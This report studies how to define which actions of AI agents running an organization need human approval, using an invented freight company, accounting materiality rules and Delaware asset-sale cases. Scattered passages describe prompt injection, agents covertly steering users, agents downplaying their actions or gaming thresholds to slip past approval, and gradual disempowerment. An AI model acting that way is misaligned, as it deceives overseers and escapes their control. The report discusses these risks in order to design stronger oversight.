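# Defining which decisions of AI-run organizations require human approval

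## What a human-approval rule has to decide

A human-approval rule lets an organization's AI agents act alone except in certain cases, where the action waits until a person allows or refuses it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending payments, running code, changing records or writing to customers. The rule's trigger is the test for whether an action must wait. People who propose such rules mostly describe the actions that should wait as "high-consequence", "high-stakes" or "significant". Software has to apply the trigger thousands of times a day, so somebody has to define these words more precisely than conversation requires.

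By late 2026 agents do much ordinary office work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a typical example in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). An agent reads photographs of travel receipts, sorts the amounts into categories and files the claim. When the company's system flags a hotel charge as too high, the agent asks whether it should look up the expense policy. At Dayos, an automation firm in Singapore, an agent reads every internal IT request and either resolves it or passes it to a person, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Healthcare agents take on insurance appeals and staffing decisions, according to *AI Agents Take On Healthcare’s Paperwork So Doctors Can Focus on Patients* (2026) from the trade outlet PYMNTS.

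Many companies still keep agents from acting at all. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to looking things up, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (July 2026). A human-approval rule lets an organization permit agents to act in general while requiring a person's approval in a few cases.

The most obvious reason to require human approval is that AI agents can make mistakes. An agent can misread what its user wanted, or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic expects both dangers to grow as businesses let agents take more consequential actions.

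An organization in which AI does the work may also drift away from what its owners, citizens or commanders want, even while each task goes well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this argument about governments by comparing them with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and respond less to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. A state that no longer needs people to staff its administration, security and justice might also become less responsive, even if its oversight boards and democratic institutions remained in place. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders who compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI will choose the AI, until operations become too opaque and complex for people to oversee. In companies, owners often learn of trouble when employees who dislike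 an instruction object or resign. The owners of a firm with almost no employees lose that source of warning.

Requiring approval for individual decisions only partly guards against drift. Thousands of small steps that each look sensible can add up to a change of course, even though each is too small to require approval. Approval can catch visible changes of direction, such as adopting a new goal, closing a division or giving an agent wider powers.

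Which decisions need approval is a separate question from who approves them and how good the approval is, and it is often the least settled of the three. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which consequential decisions the leading AI developers commit to leaving to humans. Anthropic, for example, is considering human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take over more of its research, but has not yet said which.

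The choice of approver can vary even within one firm. At Dayos, the employee who asked for a password reset confirms it, while a qualified engineer must sign off a repair to a failed connection between systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, even allows the approver to be another AI agent, though this report uses "approver" only for a person. A person's signature on a decision is weak evidence that the person made it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. Even the most careful approver can do nothing about an action that the trigger never sends for approval, so the choice of trigger comes first.

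### A freight company with five approvers

The example throughout is an invented freight company with $200 million in annual revenue. It leaves nearly all its work to AI agents, which quote prices, book hauliers, route trucks, pay suppliers, answer customers and settle claims for damaged goods. The agents take 50,000 actions each working day, and the company has five people who can approve decisions.

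If every action needed approval, each of the five would get 10,000 requests a day and have 2.9 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Because agents work through long chains of actions, IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The organization therefore has to choose which actions need human approval, based on their risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For the rest, people can monitor agents as they work, check finished actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help them monitor. The organization can also relax its approval requirements as its agents prove reliable.

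### High-consequence, high-risk, uncertain and unusual

An action is high-consequence if it changes a great deal for the organization or for anyone else. Proposals often shift from this to related ideas. Risk, as IMDA defines it, depends on both how likely something is to go wrong and how severe the result would be. An action is uncertain if the agent has real doubt about whether it is right, and unusual if it departs from what the agent normally does. Four actions at the freight company, with invented figures, show that an action can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

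| Action | Amount at stake | Chance of error | Expected loss | Routine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment to the fuel supplier | $3,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $30 | Yes |
| Guess at a smudged address on a parcel | $40 | 1 in 2 | $20 | Yes |
| Detour twice the usual length, round a closed bridge | $300 | 1 in 20 | $15 | No |
| Closing a depot | $5,000,000 | 1 in 10 | $500,000 | No |

The fuel payment, the smudged address and the detour carry about the same risk, although the payment puts 75,000 times as much at stake as the parcel. A trigger based on doubt mainly stops the smudged address, while one based on oddity stops the detour and the depot. Only a trigger based on the size of the effect stops both the payment and the depot.

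With a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, checking the $3 million fuel payment saves the company at most $30 on average, and the approver's time might do more good elsewhere. This is a serious argument for triggers based on risk. But the chance of error is an estimate based on past conditions or on the agent's own account. If an attacker has put false bank details in the supplier's last email, that estimate is wrong, while the $3 million amount is still visible on the payment.

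Even if the agents' chance of error in closing depots fell to zero, the consequence would stay the same, and the owners might still want to make the decision themselves. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in large companies, bases approval on a similar distinction between an agent's ability to start an operation and the organization's authority to permit it. Anyone who worries about drift needs approval to preserve that authority as well as catch mistakes. A trigger for high-consequence decisions should therefore begin with the size of the effect and treat doubt and oddity as additional warnings.

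IMDA's guidance helps here because it lists the factors that affect severity separately from those that affect likelihood. Severity factors include how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change what it reads, and whether anyone can undo the change. Likelihood factors include the agent's freedom to plan its own work and the complexity of the task. These factors describe a whole use of an agent, but an approval rule must sort individual actions, since the same agent may pay for both fuel supplies and office coffee.

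### Missed decisions and needless reviews

A trigger can fail by letting a high-consequence action through without review (a missed decision) or by sending an ordinary action to a person (a needless review). Suppose the trigger scores each action and holds those at or above a threshold for review. Lowering the threshold cannot add missed decisions or remove needless reviews, because every action held under the old threshold is still held under the new one.

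Suppose 20 of the freight company's 50,000 daily actions are high-consequence, and the trigger holds every payment or commitment of $50,000 or more for human approval.

| Threshold | Sent to approvers per day | High-consequence actions caught | Missed decisions | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 40 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| $5,000 | 900 | 17 | 3 | 883 |

The lower threshold catches five more decisions but adds 855 needless reviews, or 171 for each extra decision caught. At $30 of an approver's time per review, each extra catch costs about $5,100. That is worthwhile if a catch saves the company $20,000 on average, but not if it saves $1,000. This estimate excludes delay, which can matter more than wages when a loaded truck is waiting at the gate. It also assumes that the five approvers still examine every request properly after their load rises from eight requests each to 180,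 and their capacity to do so is limited.

Three decisions would not require approval even under the $5,000 threshold, and a lower threshold might not catch them either. For example, an agent spends no money when it widens another agent's access rights or deletes the customer archive. Reducing both missed decisions and unnecessary approvals requires a better measure of consequence, not a different threshold.

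Even a very accurate trigger sends approvers mostly ordinary actions, because high-consequence ones are rare. If the company's trigger caught all 20 high-consequence actions and wrongly stopped only 1% of the others, approvers would receive about 500 needless requests a day, or 25 for every one that mattered. Anthropic describes the same tension within a single task, where an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, but one that never stops to ask may misread what the user intended. Anthropic also says users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so needless reviews can make the useful ones less effective.

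### Existing proposals

The most detailed official list comes from Singapore. In version 1.5 of its framework, which it published in May 2026, IMDA advises organizations to define checkpoints that require human approval, and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in fields like healthcare or law, and actions that may trigger liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments;
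- outlier or atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users define for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Atypical behaviour is a sign that something may have gone wrong, however large or small the action, so a rule based on it would flag the freight company's detour but not its fuel payment. User-defined limits leave the user to decide which actions need approval. Only the high-stakes and irreversible categories deal with consequences, and "high-stakes" is close to a synonym for the term that needs defining, so the definition depends on IMDA's examples, which are very broad. If messages and payments make up a fifth of what the freight company's agents do, a literal reading produces 10,000 requests a day, or 2,000 for each approver. IMDA intends its examples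 as a starting point, and a company could narrow them, but deciding how to do so is the hard part. A company can't simply take messages off the list, either. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning from Salesforce that its AI could send emails that a sales manager had not reviewed or approved.

Dayos narrowed its approval requirement by scoring each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. This seems sensible for an IT desk, but the same proportions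 would not work at the freight company, where approving 30% of actions would mean 15,000 approvals a day. The third criterion is also somewhat questionable, because whether a person can realistically review a request depends on the organization's staffing rather than on what the action does.

Another approach sorts actions by the tool the agent uses. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which IMDA also describes, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, can be permanent for a given project. Software can apply this kind of rule without judgment, but the type of tool doesn't reliably show how serious an action's consequences are. A shell command may delete a scratch file or a customer database. CodeBuddy also has a monitor that can require new approval when a familiar command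 looks suspicious.

The organization could instead tell the agent to ask for approval before any consequential action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* considers this for agents whose user acts only as an approver, but acknowledges that it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. It adds that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Such an agent would also have reason to call its actions minor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) replaces the agent's discretion with a formula that combines low confidence, irreversibility and cost.

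Pope Leo XIV singled out decisions by their subject rather than by an amount or probability. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) told a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October that certain decisions must never be delegated. He said that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", as *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him in English. His examples include entering a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database. An agency may make thousands of such entries a day, nearly all of them correct, but each can seriously affect the person it names. A rule that flagged only expensive, uncertain or unusual decisions would let almost all of these entries through without human approval.

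The address could mean that nobody may delegate these decisions, so a person has to make them. It could also mean only that the decisions must remain under human oversight, in which case an AI system might decide while a person watches and can overrule it. Approval before the action satisfies the stricter reading only when the approver really decides. The Pope's list is also narrow and suits states better than firms. It would cover hardly any of the freight company's decisions, and the depot would close without a human decision.

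*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* comes closer to a list that a company could use. Under it, an agent would need human approval to block a bank account for good, restart an industrial process on which people's safety depends, send sensitive information to outsiders, make an administrative change that nobody can undo, or carry out a "high-value" financial transaction. If no approver answers in time, the system cancels the action or keeps it on hold. Most of these entries name a recognizable kind of act, but the organization has to decide what amount counts as "high-value". At the freight company, the threshold could plausibly be $5,000 or $50,000, and the choice changes the approvers' load by 860 requests a day.

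## Financial size and the materiality tests of accounting and securities law

Money is the easiest measure of a decision's consequences for software to use, because almost every payment, order and contract states an amount. Choosing the threshold is harder. An organization can set it as a fixed dollar amount or as a share of profit, revenue or assets, so that it changes with the size of the business. Auditors face a similar problem when they decide how large an error in a company's accounts must be to count as material. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

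### Fixed sums and percentages

Suppose the freight company, with $200 million in revenue, earns $6 million a year before tax. It has assets of $90 million and owes $50 million, so its net assets are $40 million. An agent wants to order trucks for $500,000. Whether a person must approve the order depends on which financial measure the threshold is based on, even if the percentages applied are ones that British auditors commonly use.

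| Measured against | Company's figure | Percentage | Threshold | Does the truck order wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $6,000,000 | 5% | $300,000 | Yes |
| Net assets | $40,000,000 | 1% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Total assets | $90,000,000 | 1% | $900,000 | No |
| Revenue | $200,000,000 | 1% | $2,000,000 | No |

Revenue is a poor basis for this company's approval threshold because hauliers have low profit margins. A threshold of 1% of revenue would let an agent commit a third of a year's profit without human approval.

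Profit is closer to what the owners stand to lose, but it is unstable. If profit fell to $1 million, the threshold would drop to $50,000. At a profit of $100,000, it would be $5,000, the level at which the five approvers receive 900 requests a day. Some tightening makes sense because a poorer company is less able to absorb losses from mistakes, but its approvers would have no more time to review the extra requests. In a year of losses, the formula gives no usable threshold.

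Auditors have the same trouble. The *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, compared the internal manuals of eight audit firms and found little or no guidance on companies that lose money. Some auditors average profit over two to four years, and three of the firms allow forecasts. An average would suit the freight company, but a forecast is riskier because the agents might produce the number that sets their own limit.

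A fixed dollar amount is predictable but becomes outdated. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed raising the threshold for a "large accelerated filer" from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The SEC also proposed raising the asset limit for a "small entity" from $5 million to $35 million, the National Law Review reports.

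Percentages have a different weakness, since they let a bigger company risk more money without approval. This is reasonable when only the owners' money is at stake, but a $20,000 loss hurts a customer just as much when the company responsible is large. For the owners' money, a sensible compromise is a dollar threshold that they recalculate once a year from average profit. The software then has a fixed number to apply, and the approvers can plan for their workload.

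### How auditors set a level

An auditor picks a benchmark and applies a percentage to get "overall materiality". For the freight company, 5% of $6 million gives $300,000. The FRC found that 5% was the most common percentage among auditors of large listed British companies who used profit as the benchmark. The manuals still allow a wide range. For an imaginary company with net assets of £500 million, overall materiality could be anywhere from £1 million to £25 million, depending on the audit firm.

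Several errors below the overall level can add up to more than it, and the auditor will probably miss some errors altogether. So auditors plan their tests around a lower figure, "performance materiality", which they reach by giving the overall level a "haircut". If the freight company's auditor works at 75%, the calculation is:

- overall materiality: $6,000,000 × 5% = $300,000;
- performance materiality: $300,000 × 75% = $225,000;
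- margin for errors that nobody finds: $300,000 − $225,000 = $75,000.

Performance materiality, the lower figure, affects how many transactions the auditor samples and which parts of the business the audit covers. Auditors set it further below overall materiality when a company has weak controls. The firms' manuals allow anywhere from 40% to 90% of the overall level, and three firms advise a lower percentage in the first year of an audit, when the auditor knows the company least. Auditors also set a "clearly trivial" level, at most 5% of overall materiality (here, $15,000), below which they don't keep track of errors. The Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB, 2022) suggested that standard setters consider minimum rules for how far performance materiality should be set below overall materiality.

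Setting the limit below the amount that matters also works well for AI agents. Owners who care about decisions above $300,000 could make a new agent stop for approval at $150,000, then raise the limit as its record improves.

The $300,000 figure itself works less well as an approval trigger, for two reasons. First, auditors compare it with the total of uncorrected errors in a year's accounts, while a trigger applies to one action at a time. An agent that makes one wrong payment of $10,000 every working day loses $2.5 million over 250 days without any payment coming near the threshold. Second, auditors measure the error, not the transaction. If the books show $3,010,000 for a fuel bill of $3,000,000, the misstatement is $10,000. A trigger has to work before anyone knows whether there is an error, so it usually has to use the whole amount at stake.

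### Why the SEC rejected percentages alone

In the late 1990s some American companies used the 5% rule of thumb to justify deliberate errors in their accounts. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complained in a speech that they "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as immaterial (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*). The SEC's staff responded in 1999 with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99), which sets out the staff's interpretation of existing law and is not a Commission rule.

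The staff considered a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%, with no single item wrong by more than 5%. Management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The staff's answer was that they may not assume this. A percentage can serve as a first step, but it can't replace an analysis of the circumstances. The staff listed nine that may make a small misstatement material:

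- it concerns something that the company can measure precisely, so imprecise estimates don't excuse it;
- it masks a change in earnings or another trend;
- it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations;
- it turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse;
- it concerns a part of the business that the company has called important;
- it affects compliance with regulations;
- it affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts;
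- it increases managers' pay;
- it conceals an unlawful transaction.

Several of these describe a small amount that crosses an important threshold. Suppose the freight company actually lost $20,000, but an agent records a $50,000 insurance refund a year early, so the company reports a profit of $30,000. The error is only 0.025% of revenue, but it changes whether the company appears to have made money, which is the first thing most investors would ask. Or suppose the company's bank can recall its loan if annual profit falls below $5 million. A $100,000 error that raises reported profit from $4.95 million to $5.05 million hides the breach.

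This reasoning also applies to actions. A $100,000 repair matters far more when it takes profit below the minimum the company's bank requires than it does in a good year. An approval rule can account for this if the software has the company's loan terms and checks how close each commitment would bring the company to breaching them.

The SEC's staff also asked companies to assess each error separately and then all of them together. If the freight company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $4 million, its profit is right but its revenue figure is still badly wrong. Errors that are harmless alone, including those left over from earlier years, may also be material in total. An approval trigger should likewise not rely on net amounts alone. If an agent commits the company to buying $2 million of fuel and selling $2 million of haulage, the company's net position is zero on paper, but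 it still owes for the fuel if the customer goes bankrupt. Deciding which actions to add together is a separate problem.

US law regulates some conduct regardless of materiality. Public companies must keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", so a deliberate false entry can be illegal even when the amount is immaterial. An auditor who discovers an illegal act must tell management, even if the act has no material effect on the accounts, unless it is clearly inconsequential.

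### The total mix, and probability times magnitude

The legal definition of materiality behind SAB 99 comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). The Court called an omitted fact material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when voting. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

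*No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (Ho, 2024) reports that John White, a former SEC official, stressed at a 2024 meeting that the test is whether a fact *would* matter, not whether it *could*. The stricter test keeps companies from overwhelming shareholders with trivia to protect themselves. Needless human reviews raise the same concern.

Shareholders also need to know about events that may never happen. In *Basic v Levinson*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988, the manufacturer Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although its officers had been meeting a potential buyer, Combustion Engineering. In December 1978 Basic's board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold their stock after the first denial sued.

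In Basic v. Levinson, the company argued that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such a bright-line rule is easier to follow but rejected it, because a rule that treats any single event as decisive will cover too much or too little. It endorsed weighing the probability of the event against its magnitude. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. Evidence of magnitude includes the size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price.

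Suppose a rival considers paying $120 million for the freight company, whose shares are worth $80 million. The owners would gain $40 million from a sale. The calculation might run as follows, using invented probabilities.

| Stage | Chance of a sale | Chance × $40 million | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone call | 2% | $0.8 million | 1% |
| Board instructs bankers | 25% | $10 million | 12.5% |
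| Companies agree on price and structure | 90% | $36 million | 45% |

Under Basic's proposed rule, only the last row would be material. Multiplying the two factors is a simplification, because the Court described balancing them and gave no percentage at which talks become material. But it shows why the second row is hard to call unimportant.

An approval rule should account for the fact that an action can be consequential before any money moves. An agent that answers the rival's email with "we would consider an offer" spends nothing, but may start a sale of the whole company. The probability here is the chance that the sale happens, not the chance that the agent has made a mistake.

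Multiplying a possible loss by its probability can also hide how large the loss could be. If the company's agent guarantees a $30 million loan to a haulier with a 0.5% chance of default, the expected loss is $150,000, half the $300,000 threshold, but a default would wipe out three quarters of the company's net assets. For guarantees and similar promises, the trigger for human approval should be based on the most the company could lose.

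US regulators are considering giving materiality a larger role. SEC Chair Paul Atkins has discussed a "materiality overlay" that would let companies omit immaterial information that specific rules otherwise require, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *SEC Chair Atkins Highlights Financial Materiality* (2026). The SEC's proposal *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would also make the requirements for reporting executives' pay "more principles-based". An approval rule could include a similar overlay, requiring human approval for a list of actions unless they are immaterial. But if the agent decides what is immaterial, it can exempt its own actions from review, and human managers' record with such discretion is not very reassuring.

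### How managers and auditors use their discretion

When a company discloses that it has corrected an error it considers immaterial, the SEC sometimes writes to ask for its reasoning. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (2019), studied companies' replies to 108 such letters, about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The companies often considered errors immaterial even when they were well above the 5% threshold. In about half the replies, the error had misstated earnings by at least 23.7% in one of the periods affected, and in three quarters by at least 7.9%.

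The managers mostly admitted these figures but often argued that abnormally low earnings in that period had inflated the percentage. When the researchers compared earnings with other periods, 17–26% of these claims looked suspect. The SEC challenged none of them. A profit-based threshold at a freight company would invite the same argument in every bad quarter.

Of the replies, 52% mentioned all nine of SAB 99's qualitative factors. But about 40% conceded that at least one factor pointed towards materiality and still called the error immaterial. The SEC challenged about 16% of all replies and was more likely to challenge those that made such a concession, which gives managers some reason not to make one. The SEC tends to ask about larger and more complicated errors, so these rates would probably be lower for ordinary errors.

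Ho reports that Preeti Choudhary, an accounting professor at the University of Arizona, examined 2,500 audits of public companies from 2004 to 2015. Auditors found no errors in 18% of them. Management waived every correction the auditor identified in 41%, and corrected everything in only 10%. So about half the companies with known errors fixed none of them. Fewer than 1% waived errors above the materiality level, but 12% of those cases later led to restatements.

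*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, links waived corrections to material misstatements and to managers' incentives to meet earnings targets. Waiving corrections may not cause the misstatements, since careless companies may have more of both. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, by the same researchers, finds that auditors don't simply apply 5% of profit, and that the materiality levels they choose also vary with revenue and assets. Higher levels are associated with less reliable accounts, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' summary of that research (CII).

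This evidence is about people correcting accounts, not AI agents seeking approval. Still, it seems unwise to let whoever wants to go ahead with a decision also choose the benchmark and explain away the result. The owners should set the benchmark beforehand, and the software should take the amount from the contract or payment where possible, not from the agent's description.

### A bribe, a free contract and a fuel bill

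Suppose an agent pays a port inspector $500 to release a container. The payment is a six-hundredth of the $300,000 threshold. Under a US audit standard, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment*, an illegal payment of an otherwise immaterial amount can be material if it could reasonably lead to a material liability or loss of revenue. If the payment has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the company $4 million in fines and lost business, the expected cost is $400,000, which is above the threshold.

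That calculation works only if somebody recognizes the payment as a bribe, and an agent might have recorded it as a handling fee. A more dependable trigger would be based on the recipient, so that any unusual payment to a public official is held for approval, whatever the amount. The company should forbid bribes outright, and the approver's job is to identify which payments are bribes.

The free contract is a harder case. An online freight exchange offers the company free membership if it books all its subcontracted trips there for ten years. The price is zero, so the contract falls below every threshold in the table. But if the company spends $20 million a year on such trips, the contract governs $200 million of spending. If the exchange's prices drift 2% above the market, the company loses $400,000 a year, or $4 million over the full term. The trigger should therefore count everything the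 contract commits the company to over its full term, whatever the stated price, although that total still omits the value of being free to leave.

The monthly fuel bill has the opposite problem, because at $3 million it is ten times the threshold, but paying it gives the owners almost no new information. The total-mix test helps because it is based on how much a fact adds to what people already know. A person could approve the supply contract once, including the supplier's bank account, the price formula and a monthly ceiling. Payments within those terms would then go through, while a new bank account or a bill above the ceiling would wait for approval. This keeps most of the protection against an attacker who sends false bank details, without requiring an approver to review the bill every month.

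### Harm without a price

A test based on financial size can miss serious harm for years, as happened at the American bank Wells Fargo. Under pressure to meet sales goals, some employees opened accounts that customers had not authorized. According to the independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, but its board learned the total only in September 2016.

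Risk managers and other control staff believed that the practices caused no "customer harm", meaning only financial harm such as fees and penalties. The bank's lawyers focused on damages, fines and restitution, which they expected to be modest. In 2013 a report for the head of the employment lawyers showed that all the related cases of the previous 18 months had settled for less than a million dollars. None of these measures included the misuse of customers' personal information or the loss of their trust.

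Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, blamed this partly on judging by relative size. Ho reports that Grundfest called it "disastrous thinking" to reason that a few thousand accounts can't be material to a bank with millions. Better warnings were available in measures other than sums of money. For example, the share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

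Grundfest also imagined an employee who steals $50,000 from a company with $500 billion in assets. The loss is trivial, but he wanted to know what else a person could steal if the company's controls allowed that theft. The same concern applies to AI agents. If the freight company's payment agents all run on the same model with the same instructions, an attacker who tricks one into paying $50 may be able to trick them all.

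## Decisions that change the organization itself

Some decisions call for human approval, whatever they cost, because they change what the organization is or who controls it. The freight company could spend $20 million on new trucks, or it could sell its trucks for $20 million and become a broker that hires other firms' trucks. Both prices may be fair, but the sale would leave the owners with a different kind of business, so they might want to decide on it themselves even if they would happily leave the purchase to an agent.

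Company law already lets directors decide most matters, including very large contracts, without consulting shareholders, but it gives shareholders a vote on a few fundamental transactions. Courts have struggled for decades to decide which asset sales are fundamental, and a similar rule for AI agents might go wrong in similar ways.

### Selling "substantially all" of a company's assets

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law matters most. Under section 271 of Delaware's corporation law, directors may sell "all or substantially all" of a company's assets only if the holders of a majority of its outstanding voting shares agree. The company must give shareholders at least 20 days' notice of the meeting. Because the majority is of all outstanding shares, not voting has the same effect as voting no. The directors may still drop the sale after shareholders approve it.

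Judges once required every shareholder to consent to such a sale, as the Delaware judge Strine (2004) recounts in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.* The legislature replaced unanimity with a vote, and in 1967 it added the words "substantially all" so that directors could not avoid the vote by keeping a little property the business didn't need. Because the phrase is vague, judges had to decide how much is enough. Delaware courts still use a test from 1974, according to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022, updated June 2026).

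The test comes from Quillen (1974), in *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* Signal had started in the oil business in 1922 and later bought an aerospace firm and Mack Trucks. When it agreed to sell its oil subsidiary for more than $480 million, a shareholder sued to demand a vote. Quillen held that directors need shareholder approval if the sale is unusual, the assets are "quantitatively vital" (the company can't operate without them), and losing them would substantially affect the company's existence and purpose. He required no vote on this sale. The oil business made up 26% of Signal's assets and 41% of its net worth, but only about 15% of its revenue and earnings. Signal had also been buying and selling whole businesses for two decades, so selling another was close to ordinary.

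Quillen was less satisfied with how the directors had set the price. They had approved the sale at a meeting that lasted a couple of hours, without an up-to-date valuation of the oil reserves, and at least three outside directors first heard of the deal there. Although the sale fell outside the list of fundamental changes, Quillen was willing to halt it over how the price was set if the shareholder put up $25 million as security, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (1974).

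Marvel (1981) reached the opposite result in *Katz v. Bregman*. Plant Industries, which made steel drums, wanted to sell its Canadian subsidiary and start making plastic drums. Marvel called this a "radical departure" from the company's successful line of business and blocked the sale until shareholders voted. The subsidiary had 51% of Plant's assets, 44.9% of its sales revenue and 52.4% of its pre-tax operating income.

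In 2004 Hollinger International agreed to sell the Telegraph Group, which published London's *Daily Telegraph*, for $1.2 billion. The company's controlling shareholder, which held 18% of the equity but 68% of the votes, demanded a shareholder vote on the sale. Strine refused to require one. He read "substantially all" as "essentially everything", not "approximately half". Hollinger International would keep a profitable group of Chicago newspapers. It had also sold most of its Canadian papers in 2000 without a vote, although its Canadian group brought in more than half its revenue at the time.

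The shareholder also argued that the *Telegraph* was the company's most prestigious paper and that its owner could dine with the Queen. Strine answered that the qualitative part of the test concerns economic quality, and that the sale price already included whatever buyers would pay for prestige.

| Business for sale | Share of assets | Share of revenue | Share of earnings | What the company would keep | Vote required? |
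|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's oil subsidiary (1974) | 26% | About 15% | About 15% | Profitable truck and aerospace businesses | No |
| Plant's Canadian subsidiary (1981) | 51% | 44.9% | 52.4% | American businesses that had just lost $4.5 million | Yes |
| Hollinger's Telegraph Group (2004) | 56–57% | 49% | 57.4% | Profitable Chicago newspapers | No |

The Telegraph's share of assets is based on the bids that Hollinger International received. By book value, it was only 35.7%. The Telegraph's share of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization is also less decisive than it looks, since the Chicago papers earned 79.4% of the total. These two earnings shares add up to more than 100% because the rest of the company lost money.

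Marvel's 1981 decision doesn't fit the other two if the test is size. On all three measures, the Telegraph was a larger part of its company than the Canadian subsidiary was of Plant, yet only Plant needed a vote. Strine called Marvel's decision a striking departure from the statute's wording. But it fits much better if the test is what the company would have left. In 1980 Plant's Canadian business made $5.3 million while its American businesses lost $4.5 million. Marvel warned that the way Plant allocated overheads and taxes might distort these figures, but if they are roughly right, shareholders would have kept about half the assets and none of the profits. Strine also noted that courts had required votes only where the remaining business was of doubtful viability. The result therefore seems defensible, though Marvel's stress on steel and plastic makes it sound as if a change of product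 were enough.

An approval rule for AI agents could use this test by having software compare the company before and after a proposed action. The freight company could sell a depot that handles 15% of its freight and carry on much as before, but it would have no business left if it gave up the operating licence that all its trucks depend on, even though the licence might have cost only a few hundred dollars.

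Borrowing the "ordinary course" part of the test is riskier. Signal and Hollinger International both avoided a shareholder vote partly because they had sold businesses before, and shareholders had years to object to the earlier sales. An agent that sells a small business unit every week could make such sales look ordinary within a month, before any owner noticed, and so expand its own authority. Only actions that a person has approved should count as precedents.

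Section 271 has also needed amending where directors could get the same result another way. Most large companies hold their assets through subsidiaries, and Hollinger International argued that a sale by a subsidiary needed no vote from the parent's shareholders. Strine left the question open, and the Delaware Code now counts the assets of wholly owned subsidiaries as the parent's. A company can still pledge all its assets as security for a loan without a shareholder vote, and if it defaults, the lender may be able to take them without one. An agent at the freight company that pledged the whole fleet would not have sold anything, but the owners could still have lost their business to a bank.

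### Numerical thresholds and the UK's retreat from voting

The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that American states can adopt, requires shareholders to approve a sale that would leave the company "without a significant continuing business activity". The Act makes this test more predictable with a safe harbour, under which no vote is necessary if the company keeps a business activity that had at least 25% of its total assets and 25% of either its revenue or its pre-tax income in the last financial year. Vermont's version is in the Vermont Statutes' *Sale of assets other than in regular course of business*. The American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020) counts 33 jurisdictions that have adopted all or substantially all of the Act.

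Signal and Hollinger International would both have passed. Signal's truck business alone had 38% of its assets and 48% of its revenue in 1972, and Hollinger's Chicago papers had 30.5% of assets by book value and 42.5% of revenue. Plant would probably have passed too, if its American operations counted as one business activity, because it was keeping 49% of its assets and about 55% of its revenue. Its shareholders would then have had no vote on the sale of the only part of the company that made money. The word "or" weakens the rule, because a business can meet the revenue condition while losing money on every sale. A version for AI agents could also require the remaining business to be profitable, but profits fluctuate, so this would sometimes force a vote on a trivial sale.

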